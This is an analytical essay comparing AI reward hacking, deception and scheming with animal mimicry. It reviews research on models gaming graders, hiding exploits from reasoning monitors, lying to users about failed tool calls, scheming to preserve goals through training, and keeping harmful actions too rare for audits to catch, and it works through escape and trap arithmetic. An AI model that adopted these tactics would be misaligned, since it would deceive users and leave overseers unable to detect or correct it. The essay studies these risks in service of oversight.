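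The models cheated more on the new tasks because they carried over a habit, not because the score for cheating on those tasks had changed, so frequency dependence does not explain this spread. Butterflies have no close equivalent, since a wing pattern that protects a mimic in one forest does not cause other species in the next forest to evolve it.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models that learn to exploit graders may also become more willing to deceive people or sabotage research. This may be because training teaches a model to care about pleasing its grader instead of doing the task. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of training what their grader liked and what others, such as users, liked. They then tracked whom the models preferred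 to please.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Perhaps it depends on the model or on details of its training. In either case, how often a model cheats does not establish why it does so.

### When developers retrain or patch the grader

A grader that learns from the policy's recent outputs is more like a bird that learns from the signals it encounters. If an exploit becomes common, more of the grader's training examples contain it, and the grader may come to reward it less.

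*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this process over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters, and its scores counted as true quality. In each round, the team collected this model's preferences between the latest policy's answers, trained a new, much smaller reward model to predict them, and trained the policy on the smaller model's scores.

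Retraining reduced exploitation of the small reward model. In the first round, long training made the policy exploit the model so heavily that the policy's true score fell below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even after long training. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained under every method tested.

Negative frequency dependence might produce this result, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. The team compared average scores and did not track whether particular exploits lost their reward as they became common. The best method also kept all the preferences from earlier rounds, so its new reward models had more data. When the amount of data stayed the same, a mixture of old and new preferences was only slightly better than new ones alone. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than whether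 the data covered old exploits.

The best method also returned the policy to its original state before each round. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Similarly, in a balance between mimics and plain butterflies, the plain form can recover only if some of it survives.

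Developers can also train a grader to reject particular exploits. After Li, Wu and Liu's policy learned to give empty answers, they trained the grader to reject strings that had fooled it. The average number of wrong answers the grader accepted during a run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on two sets of problems recurred. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained graders 9–31% of the time.

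Developers can correct an exploit more thoroughly by checking something closer to what they want. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that required inferring a general rule from examples. The original checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels, so some models just listed the labels, in one case on up to 74% of hard puzzles. A second checker, which tested answers on an equivalent form of the puzzle, almost eliminated the gap between the training score and the true score.

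Neither correction shows frequency dependence, because both lower the exploit's score whether it is rare or common.

In other experiments, exploits changed form. Williams and colleagues trained one chatbot on user approval and gave it a ticket-booking tool that always failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The team then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to steer users away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This tactic was harder for the filter to recognise.

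Policies can exploit better judges too. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reasoned before scoring with judges that did not. Policies exploited the simpler judges at every size. Policies trained with the reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality, and one of these policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Researchers who relied on the stronger judge alone might have counted this as an improvement.

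Penalties based on an imperfect monitor can also favour hidden exploits. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports experiments in which models trained with such penalties learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor catches every obvious exploit but no subtle ones, and a penalty cancels the reward for each one caught. If both kinds score 0.9 when undetected and honest work scores 0.6, the model stops using obvious exploits and comes to rely on subtle ones. Detected exploits fall to zero, but the total number of exploits may rise.

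Hu and colleagues describe GRAFT, an alternative to penalties. When a monitor detects cheating, training updates only a separate set of parameters, which developers remove afterwards. Because the monitor does not affect the score, training does not reward the model for evading it. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, removing the separate set reduced or stopped cheating, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, while the models kept most of what they had learned about the task. The tests used simple monitors, and it is unclear how well GRAFT would work against more varied cheating.

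These changes of form resemble the drongo's false alarms more than the spread of a single wing pattern. A correction can make one exploit unrewarding while another takes its place, just as babblers can stop fleeing from one alarm and still flee from the next. A strict limit on each exploit may therefore not keep the total amount of exploitation low. But wild drongos already have several calls, whereas a policy often has to discover a new exploit during training.

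*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better graders, other changes to training, or a shift to exploits that are harder to detect could explain such a drop. Comparing finished models doesn't show whether cheating became less rewarding as it spread.

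### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. If training scores this reasoning as well as the answer, a model may learn to hide those signs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run that was not used for any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

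If the 26% rise in these features reflects an equal rise in exploits, the two percentages give a rough picture of what happened.

| For every 100 exploits at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Exploits that it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All exploits | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, exploits the model didn't mention in its reasoning became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall in cheating terms greatly overstates any improvement in behaviour. A model can use fewer of these terms in each piece of reasoning and still mention the exploit.

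To someone monitoring the model, reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is a signal of honest work, and an unmentioned exploit mimics that signal. Suppose 10% of solutions were exploits at the start, and honest solutions never mentioned cheating. Among solutions whose reasoning didn't mention cheating, the share of exploits would then rise from about 1.2% at the start to about 5% at the end. The signal would still be correct about 95% of the time, but a monitor that relied on it would miss far more cheating than before.

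Google also examined a comparable run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused their decline in the first run. It is weaker evidence that this training caused the 26% increase in cheating, which might have happened anyway.

The result doesn't show either kind of frequency dependence, because the figures cover only how often the model cheated and how often it mentioned cheating, not whether an exploit earned more or less reward as hidden exploits became common.

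## Where does the comparison with a single trained model fail?

The replicator equation treats a policy's honest answers and its exploits like two kinds of butterfly in one forest. This helps predict which behaviour training will reinforce on a given set of tasks. But mimics and the species they copy are separate lineages, whereas a policy's honest answers and exploits come from the same parameters, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves.

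### Editing one model instead of sorting many animals

When a bird eats a mimic, the other butterflies don't change, and the species it imitates stays poisonous however many mimics there are. In a policy, each exploit replaces an honest answer, so at an exploit rate of 99% hardly any honest work remains. A poisonous species can also evolve to look less like its mimics, but honest answers have no separate lineage, so they become easier to tell from exploits only if the grader rewards the difference.

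Training can also change a behaviour on tasks where nobody rewarded or penalised it, as when cheating carried over to new tasks in the GPT-4.1 experiments. In a partly similar way, a harmful gene variant can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome and offspring inherit the two together. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Sexual reproduction shuffles chromosomes and gradually separates such pairs, so natural selection can act on each variant separately. Training has no such shuffling, so two behaviours can change together whenever they depend on the same parameters.

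Suppose a model cheats on 30% of programming tasks and 30% of research tasks, and developers penalise cheating only in programming. If one general habit produces both kinds of cheating, both may decline. If the model learns that only programming tasks carry a penalty, it may keep cheating in research.

In the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, two sets of tasks contained the same questions and differed only in a label. The model first answered 40% of each set correctly. Training on the set that Alice answered raised the model's accuracy on that set to 63%, but reduced its accuracy to zero on the other set, where Alice always refused.

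The team repeated this with six labels and 20 policies. Each policy answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest, so half of the policies answered any given label. Training on three labels selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions from later than a certain year. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the answers for each year in turn, but the model still refused every question from 2027.

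The researchers had taught the model these policies beforehand, and none of the policies in the last version answered questions from 2027. The experiments therefore show that training can select good behaviour on the training tasks together with bad behaviour elsewhere, but they don't show how often this happens when the model hasn't been taught such policies first.

Comparing a trained model to a population remains useful for behaviours that compete on the same tasks. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* extends the comparison by matching mutation to a term in the training rule that favours varied output. Such a term can keep a rare behaviour, honest or not, from dying out.

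### Choosing how rarely to deceive

An individual mimetic butterfly cannot control how common mimics become. Mimics increase until their advantage is gone, even though each additional one weakens the protection of all the others. A single policy differs because it bears the full consequences of its own deception.

Recall the example in which honest work scores 0.6, an unchecked exploit scores 0.9, and developers check outputs at twice the exploit rate. The exploit rate settles at one in six. At that rate, the policy scores 0.6 on average, exactly what it would get if it never cheated. Its average score at an exploit rate of x is

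0.9x(1 − 2x) + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 + 0.3x − 1.8x²,

which is highest when x is 1/12. A policy that cheated half as often would therefore do slightly better, with an average of 0.6125.

Ordinary training probably wouldn't reach this lower rate. It compares the scores of individual outputs under the current level of checking, and an exploit scores better than honest work whenever the rate is below one in six. A model that could reason about how its developers would respond might use exploits less often.

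Keeping harmful actions rare matters more if a single discovery has serious consequences. Suppose developers examine 1,000 outputs before release and withdraw the model if they find one harmful action. If the model acts harmfully once in 100 outputs, they will almost certainly notice. If it does so once in 100,000, they have a 1% chance of noticing, and the model will act harmfully about ten times in its next million outputs. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that leading models can take actions at very low rates when told to, though they had to write out reasoning that a monitor could read.

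A model could also reserve deception for particular occasions, as drongos do when they rob other animals. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps its designers but steals from users who aren't paying attention. If the tests never include an inattentive user, the assistant will steal in none of them, however often it steals in use. A low rate of deception in testing therefore cannot establish that deception is rare elsewhere. An average score can similarly hide exploits that a model uses selectively.

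Good oversight may still keep deception rare. Apollo Research describes a model that has unwanted goals but always behaves as its designers intend, because they would certainly catch any misbehaviour. Such a model may be safe in practice, but it could misbehave if oversight weakened.

### Scheming, when the training score is right

A model that schemes may deserve its training score, unlike one that uses an exploit to get a score its work doesn't deserve, because the scheming model behaves well in training to keep or gain the chance to pursue other goals later. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called this possibility "deceptive alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserves the word "scheming" for models that do well in training as a way to gain power for themselves or other AIs.

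Many kinds of deception fall outside this definition. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a hypothetical AI that developers reward whenever a real bank account's balance rises. If it learns to send fraudulent emails, it deceives the recipients, but it need not know that it is in training or have any hidden aim beyond the money.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate scheming with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and the developers can change its goal only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the last three.

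This works only if the model has a goal that extends beyond the next update, has some idea of what training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

The robot's plan also depends on its goal surviving training. If the goal survives with probability q, the robot makes an average of 3q visits to B by waiting and one by going there immediately, so waiting is better only if q is above one-third. Carlsmith considers survival uncertain because training continues to adjust a model even when it behaves well, and may change its goals along with its skills.

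During the first two runs, the robot goes to A, so the grader is right to give it full marks. A more careful inspection would confirm the score. The developers make a mistake when they infer from these runs where the robot will go later.

Good scores may provide no evidence against scheming. Suppose one in ten models schemes, and schemers and honest models both pass a test 99% of the time. Among the models that pass, one in ten is still a schemer, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would not change that proportion. By contrast, a bird that eats a mimic learns something about whether prey that look like it are worth eating.

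A good training record can still resemble a warning signal, because developers would give such records less weight if they often saw models with good records misbehave later. The mimic share would be the fraction of models with good records that scheme. But developers would start to discount good records only after schemers revealed themselves, and this would not make scheming less rewarding during training.

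Carlsmith notes that some schemers would accept a lower score on particular tasks, for example by hiding a dangerous ability or putting a security flaw into a developer's code. But they might avoid such acts until they were very confident of escaping detection, because a caught schemer would warn humans and let researchers study how it came to scheme. A period without incidents could therefore mean either that few models scheme or that schemers are waiting.

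### How likely is scheming?

Estimates of how likely a model is to scheme differ widely. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* contrasts Evan Hubinger, who argues that scheming is likely without specific measures to prevent it, with a writer called DavidW, who puts the chance below 1%. Carlsmith estimated about 25% for a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks.

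Carlsmith is concerned mainly because many different goals could lead a model to scheme. A model whose goal was money, knowledge or its own survival might reason that it should do well in training first. Far fewer goals would produce good training performance without scheming. Training might happen to produce one of the goals that lead to scheming, or it might turn a model into a schemer because this was an easy way to improve its score.

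Sceptics reply that the order in which a model learns things matters. A language model learns from ordinary text what people mean by following instructions and behaving ethically, before developers train it to pursue long-term goals. If it understands the intended goal first, training can directly motivate it to pursue that goal. Sceptics also argue that training improves performance on current tasks, so caring slightly more about the distant future would bring a model no immediate reward.

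Carlsmith adds that schemers must do extra reasoning, such as looking for opportunities to misbehave, and that this may reduce their scores. However, if the reduction is small, selection would remove scheming slowly. If an honest disposition scores 0.6 and a scheming one 0.594, the replicator equation takes about 770 units of time to reduce scheming from 50% to 1%. In the earlier example, an exploit with an advantage of 0.3 rose from 1% to 50% in 15 units.

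Some evidence that has appeared since these estimates makes it more plausible that a model could understand its training well enough to scheme. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use, and studies in which models reason about what a grader might prefer. This evidence does not show that models have goals that would give them a reason to scheme.

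The frequency limit on mimicry gives little support to either side of the debate over how likely scheming is. Sceptics cannot rely on scheming becoming less rewarding as it spreads, because a schemer that does good work gets the same score whether it is the only one or one of thousands. The obstacles they describe would apply however common scheming was. The success of rare mimics does not suggest that scheming is likely either, because a rare mimic benefits from predators that have learned to avoid the butterflies it resembles, and training gives a schemer no comparable advantage for being rare.

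### Copies that fail together

Mimics usually become more common over generations, which gives birds time to sample them and adjust. Copies of an AI model share their parameters, so they can share a disposition to deceive. If a developer replaces an honest version with a scheming one, the proportion of copies that would deceive can go from zero to 100% in a single release.

Suppose a company uses 100 AI systems, and each has a 10% chance of betraying it when a certain opportunity arises. If the systems act independently, about ten will betray the company, and the chance that none does is only 0.003%. The company will probably see an early betrayal and can withdraw the rest. If all 100 are copies that behave identically, there is a 90% chance that none betrays the company and a 10% chance that all do. The average number of betrayals is the same, but the company has no small group of failures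 to learn from.

Copies of a model may behave differently because they receive different instructions and encounter different situations, and because many models' outputs are partly random. One copy might therefore reveal the deception before the others act. Developers could then correct or withdraw every copy, whereas a bird that discovers one mimic learns little about butterflies that look different.

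Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which early betrayals do serious damage but people can still recover. As society relies on automated systems to manage a more complex world, people eventually become unable to recover if many of those systems fail at once. Christiano suggests this may first happen during a war or natural disaster, when people are less able to respond.

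If the first failure is irreversible, overseers cannot learn from it. They can still use the break-even calculation for trusting a cleaner fish to work out how much risk is worth taking. If disaster would be 9,999 times as bad as successful use is good, trust is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000. But an overseer would need about 30,000 independent cases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Thirty thousand uses of one model are not independent cases, because a disposition to wait for one opportunity could affect the model's behaviour in all of them.

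Biologists face a similar puzzle with deadly coral snakes. A predator that dies from its first bite cannot learn from it, so it is unclear how predators learn to avoid the snakes' coloured rings. They may learn from less dangerous snakes with the same rings. The deadly species would then be the mimic and the milder one the model species, an arrangement known as Emsleyan or Mertensian mimicry. Predators might also learn by watching others die, as exploratory tests on baboons in 1977 suggested they could. Some predators, such as motmots, avoid the pattern without learning.

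Each answer has a possible counterpart in AI. Developers could learn from a weaker model that schemes badly, or from a failure at another company, provided the damage was limited. But a stronger model may behave differently, and one that schemed carefully would try to avoid minor incidents that could expose it. Inborn aversion is harder to reproduce, because it can evolve only if some predators survive to breed after others have died. If one AI failure affected everyone, no unaffected group would be left to benefit from the lesson.

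### What overseers can do that birds cannot

Overseers can prepare for a failure that has never happened. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, used reasoning about training to describe scheming, without waiting for a harmful example. Developers also choose the tasks a model encounters and the behaviour they reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares them to the people who bred dogs from wolves, and notes that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. It adds that training can adjust behaviour more precisely than breeding, where breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear.

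Dogs are encouraging evidence that selection can produce good behaviour, but weaker evidence about scheming, because a dog doesn't know it is part of a breeding programme and cannot behave well to influence its descendants. A model that understands its developers' intentions may adopt them or merely use them to predict what will earn a good score.

Tests can expose some of these differences. Carlsmith points out that a model that aims only for a high score on the current task should misbehave openly if a test rewards it for doing so. A schemer might still hide its bad behaviour, because it behaves well for reasons beyond the test.

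Traps can also deter a schemer that cannot distinguish them from real opportunities. Suppose a successful escape is worth nine times as much to it as being caught would lose it. If a fraction t of apparent opportunities are traps, trying to escape is worthwhile only when

9(1 − t) − t > 0,

which is true when t is below 90%. Here the overseers are the ones using mimicry, and they can choose the mimic share. Adding traps strengthens deterrence, although a schemer that avoids them all will also avoid detection. The method fails if the model can recognise the traps.

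Researchers can also search for rare behaviour instead of waiting to encounter it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) concentrated testing on inputs that produce increasingly severe behaviour, then estimated how likely that behaviour is under a specified range of inputs, using as few as 200 evaluations. With 200 random tests, the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 outputs is only 0.2%. However, their experiments concerned excessive resource use, and a scheming model that recognised the search might behave well throughout.

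Some methods do not depend on catching bad behaviour. Apollo Research recommends studying how a model developed, including versions saved during training, because the finished model may be better at hiding its goals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to turn a model's internal activity into text. An accurate translation could reveal a plan to misbehave while the model was still doing good work. Predators can sometimes taste prey before swallowing it, but they cannot inspect a plan for future behaviour.

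*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigation helps only if people can recover from the first failure, so auditing and monitoring matter more when a failure might be irreversible.

These advantages may shrink as models improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement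 learning and training on other models' text can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects written reasoning to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable.

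## Does the limit return when there are many AI models?

Training changes a single policy, but in a market separate AI models compete, as mimic and non-mimic butterflies do. Developers drop some models and build on others, and users switch between them. The market also has receivers, such as users and testers, who meet many examples and may learn to discount a signal. Without that response, competition doesn't produce a frequency limit.

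### Selection without a sceptical receiver

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up selection among 20 agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own. All 20 ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. They answered arithmetic questions for pay. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how payment worked or how well they had done, so they could not plan around the rules.

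Every answer earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent lost money unless it was right at least 80% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, wrong answers brought no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents that wrote out less of their working survived longer, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

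In the second market, an agent gained as much from a wrong answer when most answers were wrong as when few were. So inaccuracy had no frequency-dependent limit there, even though the agents competed and the losers disappeared.

Users can also select AI models without knowing how those models behave. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who copy the AI model and general attitude of more successful users. They can find out how satisfied another user is, but not what strategy that user's assistant follows. An assistant that did well by deceiving outsiders could spread this way among users who didn't know about the deception.

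Selling to an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts from a client that saw only their public statements. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The client never found out whether the winner could do the work, so it had no reason to become suspicious. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their agents revised their instructions only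 once. To show stability, the researchers would have to test whether honest bidders do worse than deceptive ones when honest bidders are rare.

### Testing a population of models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates AI models that reproduce according to their test results. Each model has a set of "beliefs", meaning anything that influences its answers. Each belief has a score, which it earns on a test of good behaviour, and a true value, which is its actual effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its score is positive and its true value is negative.

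A model's fitness, F, is the average score of the beliefs that the test questions bring out. Its chance of being chosen as a parent of the next generation is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets how much test results matter. If β is 5, a model with a fitness of 0.7 is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one with a fitness of 0.2. True value affects selection only through its correlation with the score. With no correlation, the average share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from a quarter at the start to about 35% at the end, while no beliefs were deceptive with a perfect correlation.

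In a more elaborate version, beliefs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average score of 0.7 and an average value of 0.7. Deceptive beliefs had the same average score but an average value of −0.7, and neutral beliefs had an average score of 0.2 and an average value of 0.1. The test stayed fixed and beliefs did not mutate. The final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8% when a tenth of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 55.3% when half did.

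Selection favours deceptive beliefs over neutral ones, but the rise from 10% to 31.8% probably overstates its effect. The first figure counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the second counts every belief with a positive score and a negative value. Neutral beliefs have an average value so close to zero that many of them may be included in the second figure. If the other 90% were half benign and half neutral, and selection removed all the neutral ones, beliefs from the deceptive cluster would rise to only 10 in 55, or 18%.

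The rise also isn't evidence of positive frequency dependence, because under a fixed test, as under a fixed grader, a belief's score doesn't depend on how common it is. A typical deceptive belief has a constant advantage over a neutral one and no advantage over a benign one, so chance largely decides whether the deceptive or the benign belief survives.

Eicher then introduced adaptive tests, which added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, much as birds attack more look-alikes when mimics are common. Separately, Eicher let evaluators improve, so that scores correlated more closely with true value.

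Adaptive tests alone lowered average true value by 0.060. Based on the equations, this may be because a deceptive belief still earns its usual positive score when a new question brings it out. Better evaluators alone reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered average fitness. Combining both changes with mutation, which randomly replaces some beliefs, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while fitness hardly changed.

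Eicher treats the loss of fitness under better evaluators as a serious drawback because developers want models that score well. But a stricter test should give deceptive models lower scores, so part of that loss may show that the test is working.

The simulation uses assumed distributions, and it assumes that beliefs act independently and that all evaluators judge alike. No run combined better evaluators with adaptive tests without mutation, so the contribution of each is unclear. The runs with adaptive tests also all started with the same share of deceptive beliefs. Varying that share would show whether deception loses its advantage as it spreads.

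### When tailored job applications became cheap

A change in online hiring is evidence about real receivers. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take some effort, and workers who made that effort tended to do the job well. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, anyone could produce a tailored proposal in seconds. The platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and employers could not see who had used it.

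In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each fitted the job. They estimated how much more an employer would pay for a better-scoring proposal, given the worker's price, reputation and other details.

| | Before ChatGPT | After AI writing spread |
|---|---|---|
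| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Worth to employers of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in chance of being hired for 3 extra points | 30–40% | about 10% |
| Increase in chance of a five-star result for 1 extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Employers did discount the signal by more than the dollar figures suggest, because scores became more spread out and one standard deviation covered more points. By the same estimates, an extra point was worth about $9 before and $3 afterwards. But employers still paid something for tailoring that no longer predicted good work among the people they hired. They may have been slow to adjust, as the great tits were when their prey changed.

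The comparison with mimicry is imperfect because skilled workers may use the writing tool too. Their tailored proposals aren't false, but they no longer distinguish good workers from poor ones.

The timing supports the idea that employers responded to the spread of easily made copies. The hiring advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and shrank further once the platform had its own tool. But the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed the kind of work employers outsourced. Employers in the sample posted fewer than two jobs each on average in each period, so few can have learned mainly from their own bad hires. They may have noticed that proposals had begun to sound alike, or heard about ChatGPT elsewhere, whereas a bird has no comparable way to learn that mimics are spreading.

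Average scores kept rising after the tool appeared, even though a high score brought less benefit. Mimics stop spreading only once the plain form does equally well, so a worker who can generate a tailored proposal in seconds has little reason to go back to a generic one while tailoring brings any advantage. Scepticism can therefore make a signal nearly worthless without making false signals rare.

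Honest senders lose too, as the mimicked species does when birds stop avoiding its colours. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Receivers may do better by finding a feature that copies lack. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters, but mostly in standard sections that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Employers can also use another signal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.

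### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents that work together can learn from one another's exploits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed to report such faults and not to write code just to pass the test.

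Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats agents could see.

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
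|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The high starting rate for Luna probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents given this sentence cheated without having seen a cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who were not given it.

This is positive frequency dependence, because an agent becomes more likely to cheat as cheating becomes more common around it. The reward for cheating stays the same, but more agents see that it works. However, the first example produces most of the effect, and each further one adds less.

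Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model, and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These two rates give a rough estimate of how cheating spreads. If 1% of agents cheat and are scattered at random, about 6% of agents have a cheating neighbour, and about 4.5% should cheat in the next round. If 10% cheat, nearly half have a cheating neighbour, and the rate should rise to about 22%. It would level off at about 42% because almost every agent would then have a cheating neighbour, even though the cheat would still work.

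The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours. If agents cheat more on some problems than on others, agents working on those problems will also have more neighbours that cheat. The team experiments are better evidence of causation, because in most of them Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

Better detection helped less than the example of birds might suggest. An AI reviewer that replaced the automatic test accepted only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A rejected cheat stays where other agents can read it, whereas a bird that catches a mimic eats it. Warnings from honest agents were more useful in the networks, where they kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

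The spread also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The agents' parameters never changed, so the experiments show that cheating can spread through shared work, but not that it becomes a lasting habit.

Whether a rare exploit spreads in this way also depends on how often honest work succeeds. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, each agent sees k programs that passed the tests. Let θ be its chance of copying an exploit if exactly one of the k contains it, and u its chance of passing honestly when none does. While exploits are rare, their share of passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

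kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an exploit dies out if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, because the factor is about 0.6. If they succeed only 30% of the time, the factor is about 1.7 and the exploit spreads. Honest successes protect the group by giving agents other programs to copy. In the experiments, exploits persisted in several groups of agents working on hard problems, and in one case they became more common after the agent that introduced them had left.

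Hu and colleagues also tested AI systems that assign tasks to other agents. Several chose an agent more often when it had been trained to exploit the tests than when it had not. Selection among agents can therefore favour an exploit even if no other agent copies it.

### When can users keep deception in check?

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which developers and users adapt to each other. Developers release safe or unsafe systems, and each user deals with one developer for ten rounds. In the main numerical example, a user gains 4 in each round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 whenever someone uses its system, and either spends 0.5 on safety or pays a fine of 0.1 if its system is unsafe and someone uses it. Users who check stop using an unsafe system after the first round.

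Suppose everyone tries the system and a fraction x of users never check. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from those users but an average of only 0.39 from the others, so it does better than a safe developer, which earns 3.5, when

3.9x + 0.39(1 − x) > 3.5,

which is true when x is above about 89%. Unsafe developers therefore depend on widespread trust, and their success gives users a reason to withdraw it.

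How soon users do so depends on the cost of checking. A user who checks every round saves an average of 0.72 a round when the developer is unsafe. If checking costs 0.1 a round, it is worthwhile once more than 14% of developers are unsafe. If it costs 0.5, the threshold is 69%, and if it costs 1, checking is never worthwhile.

The simulations followed this pattern. When the cost of checking was low, safe developers took over. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled between trust and exploitation. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers stopped spending on safety, and eventually most users gave up on AI, which left even safe developers without customers.

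A fine of more than 0.5 would make safety the better choice even if users never checked, as long as they kept using the systems. Deception would then be a disadvantage at any frequency, instead of only after it became common enough to make users suspicious.

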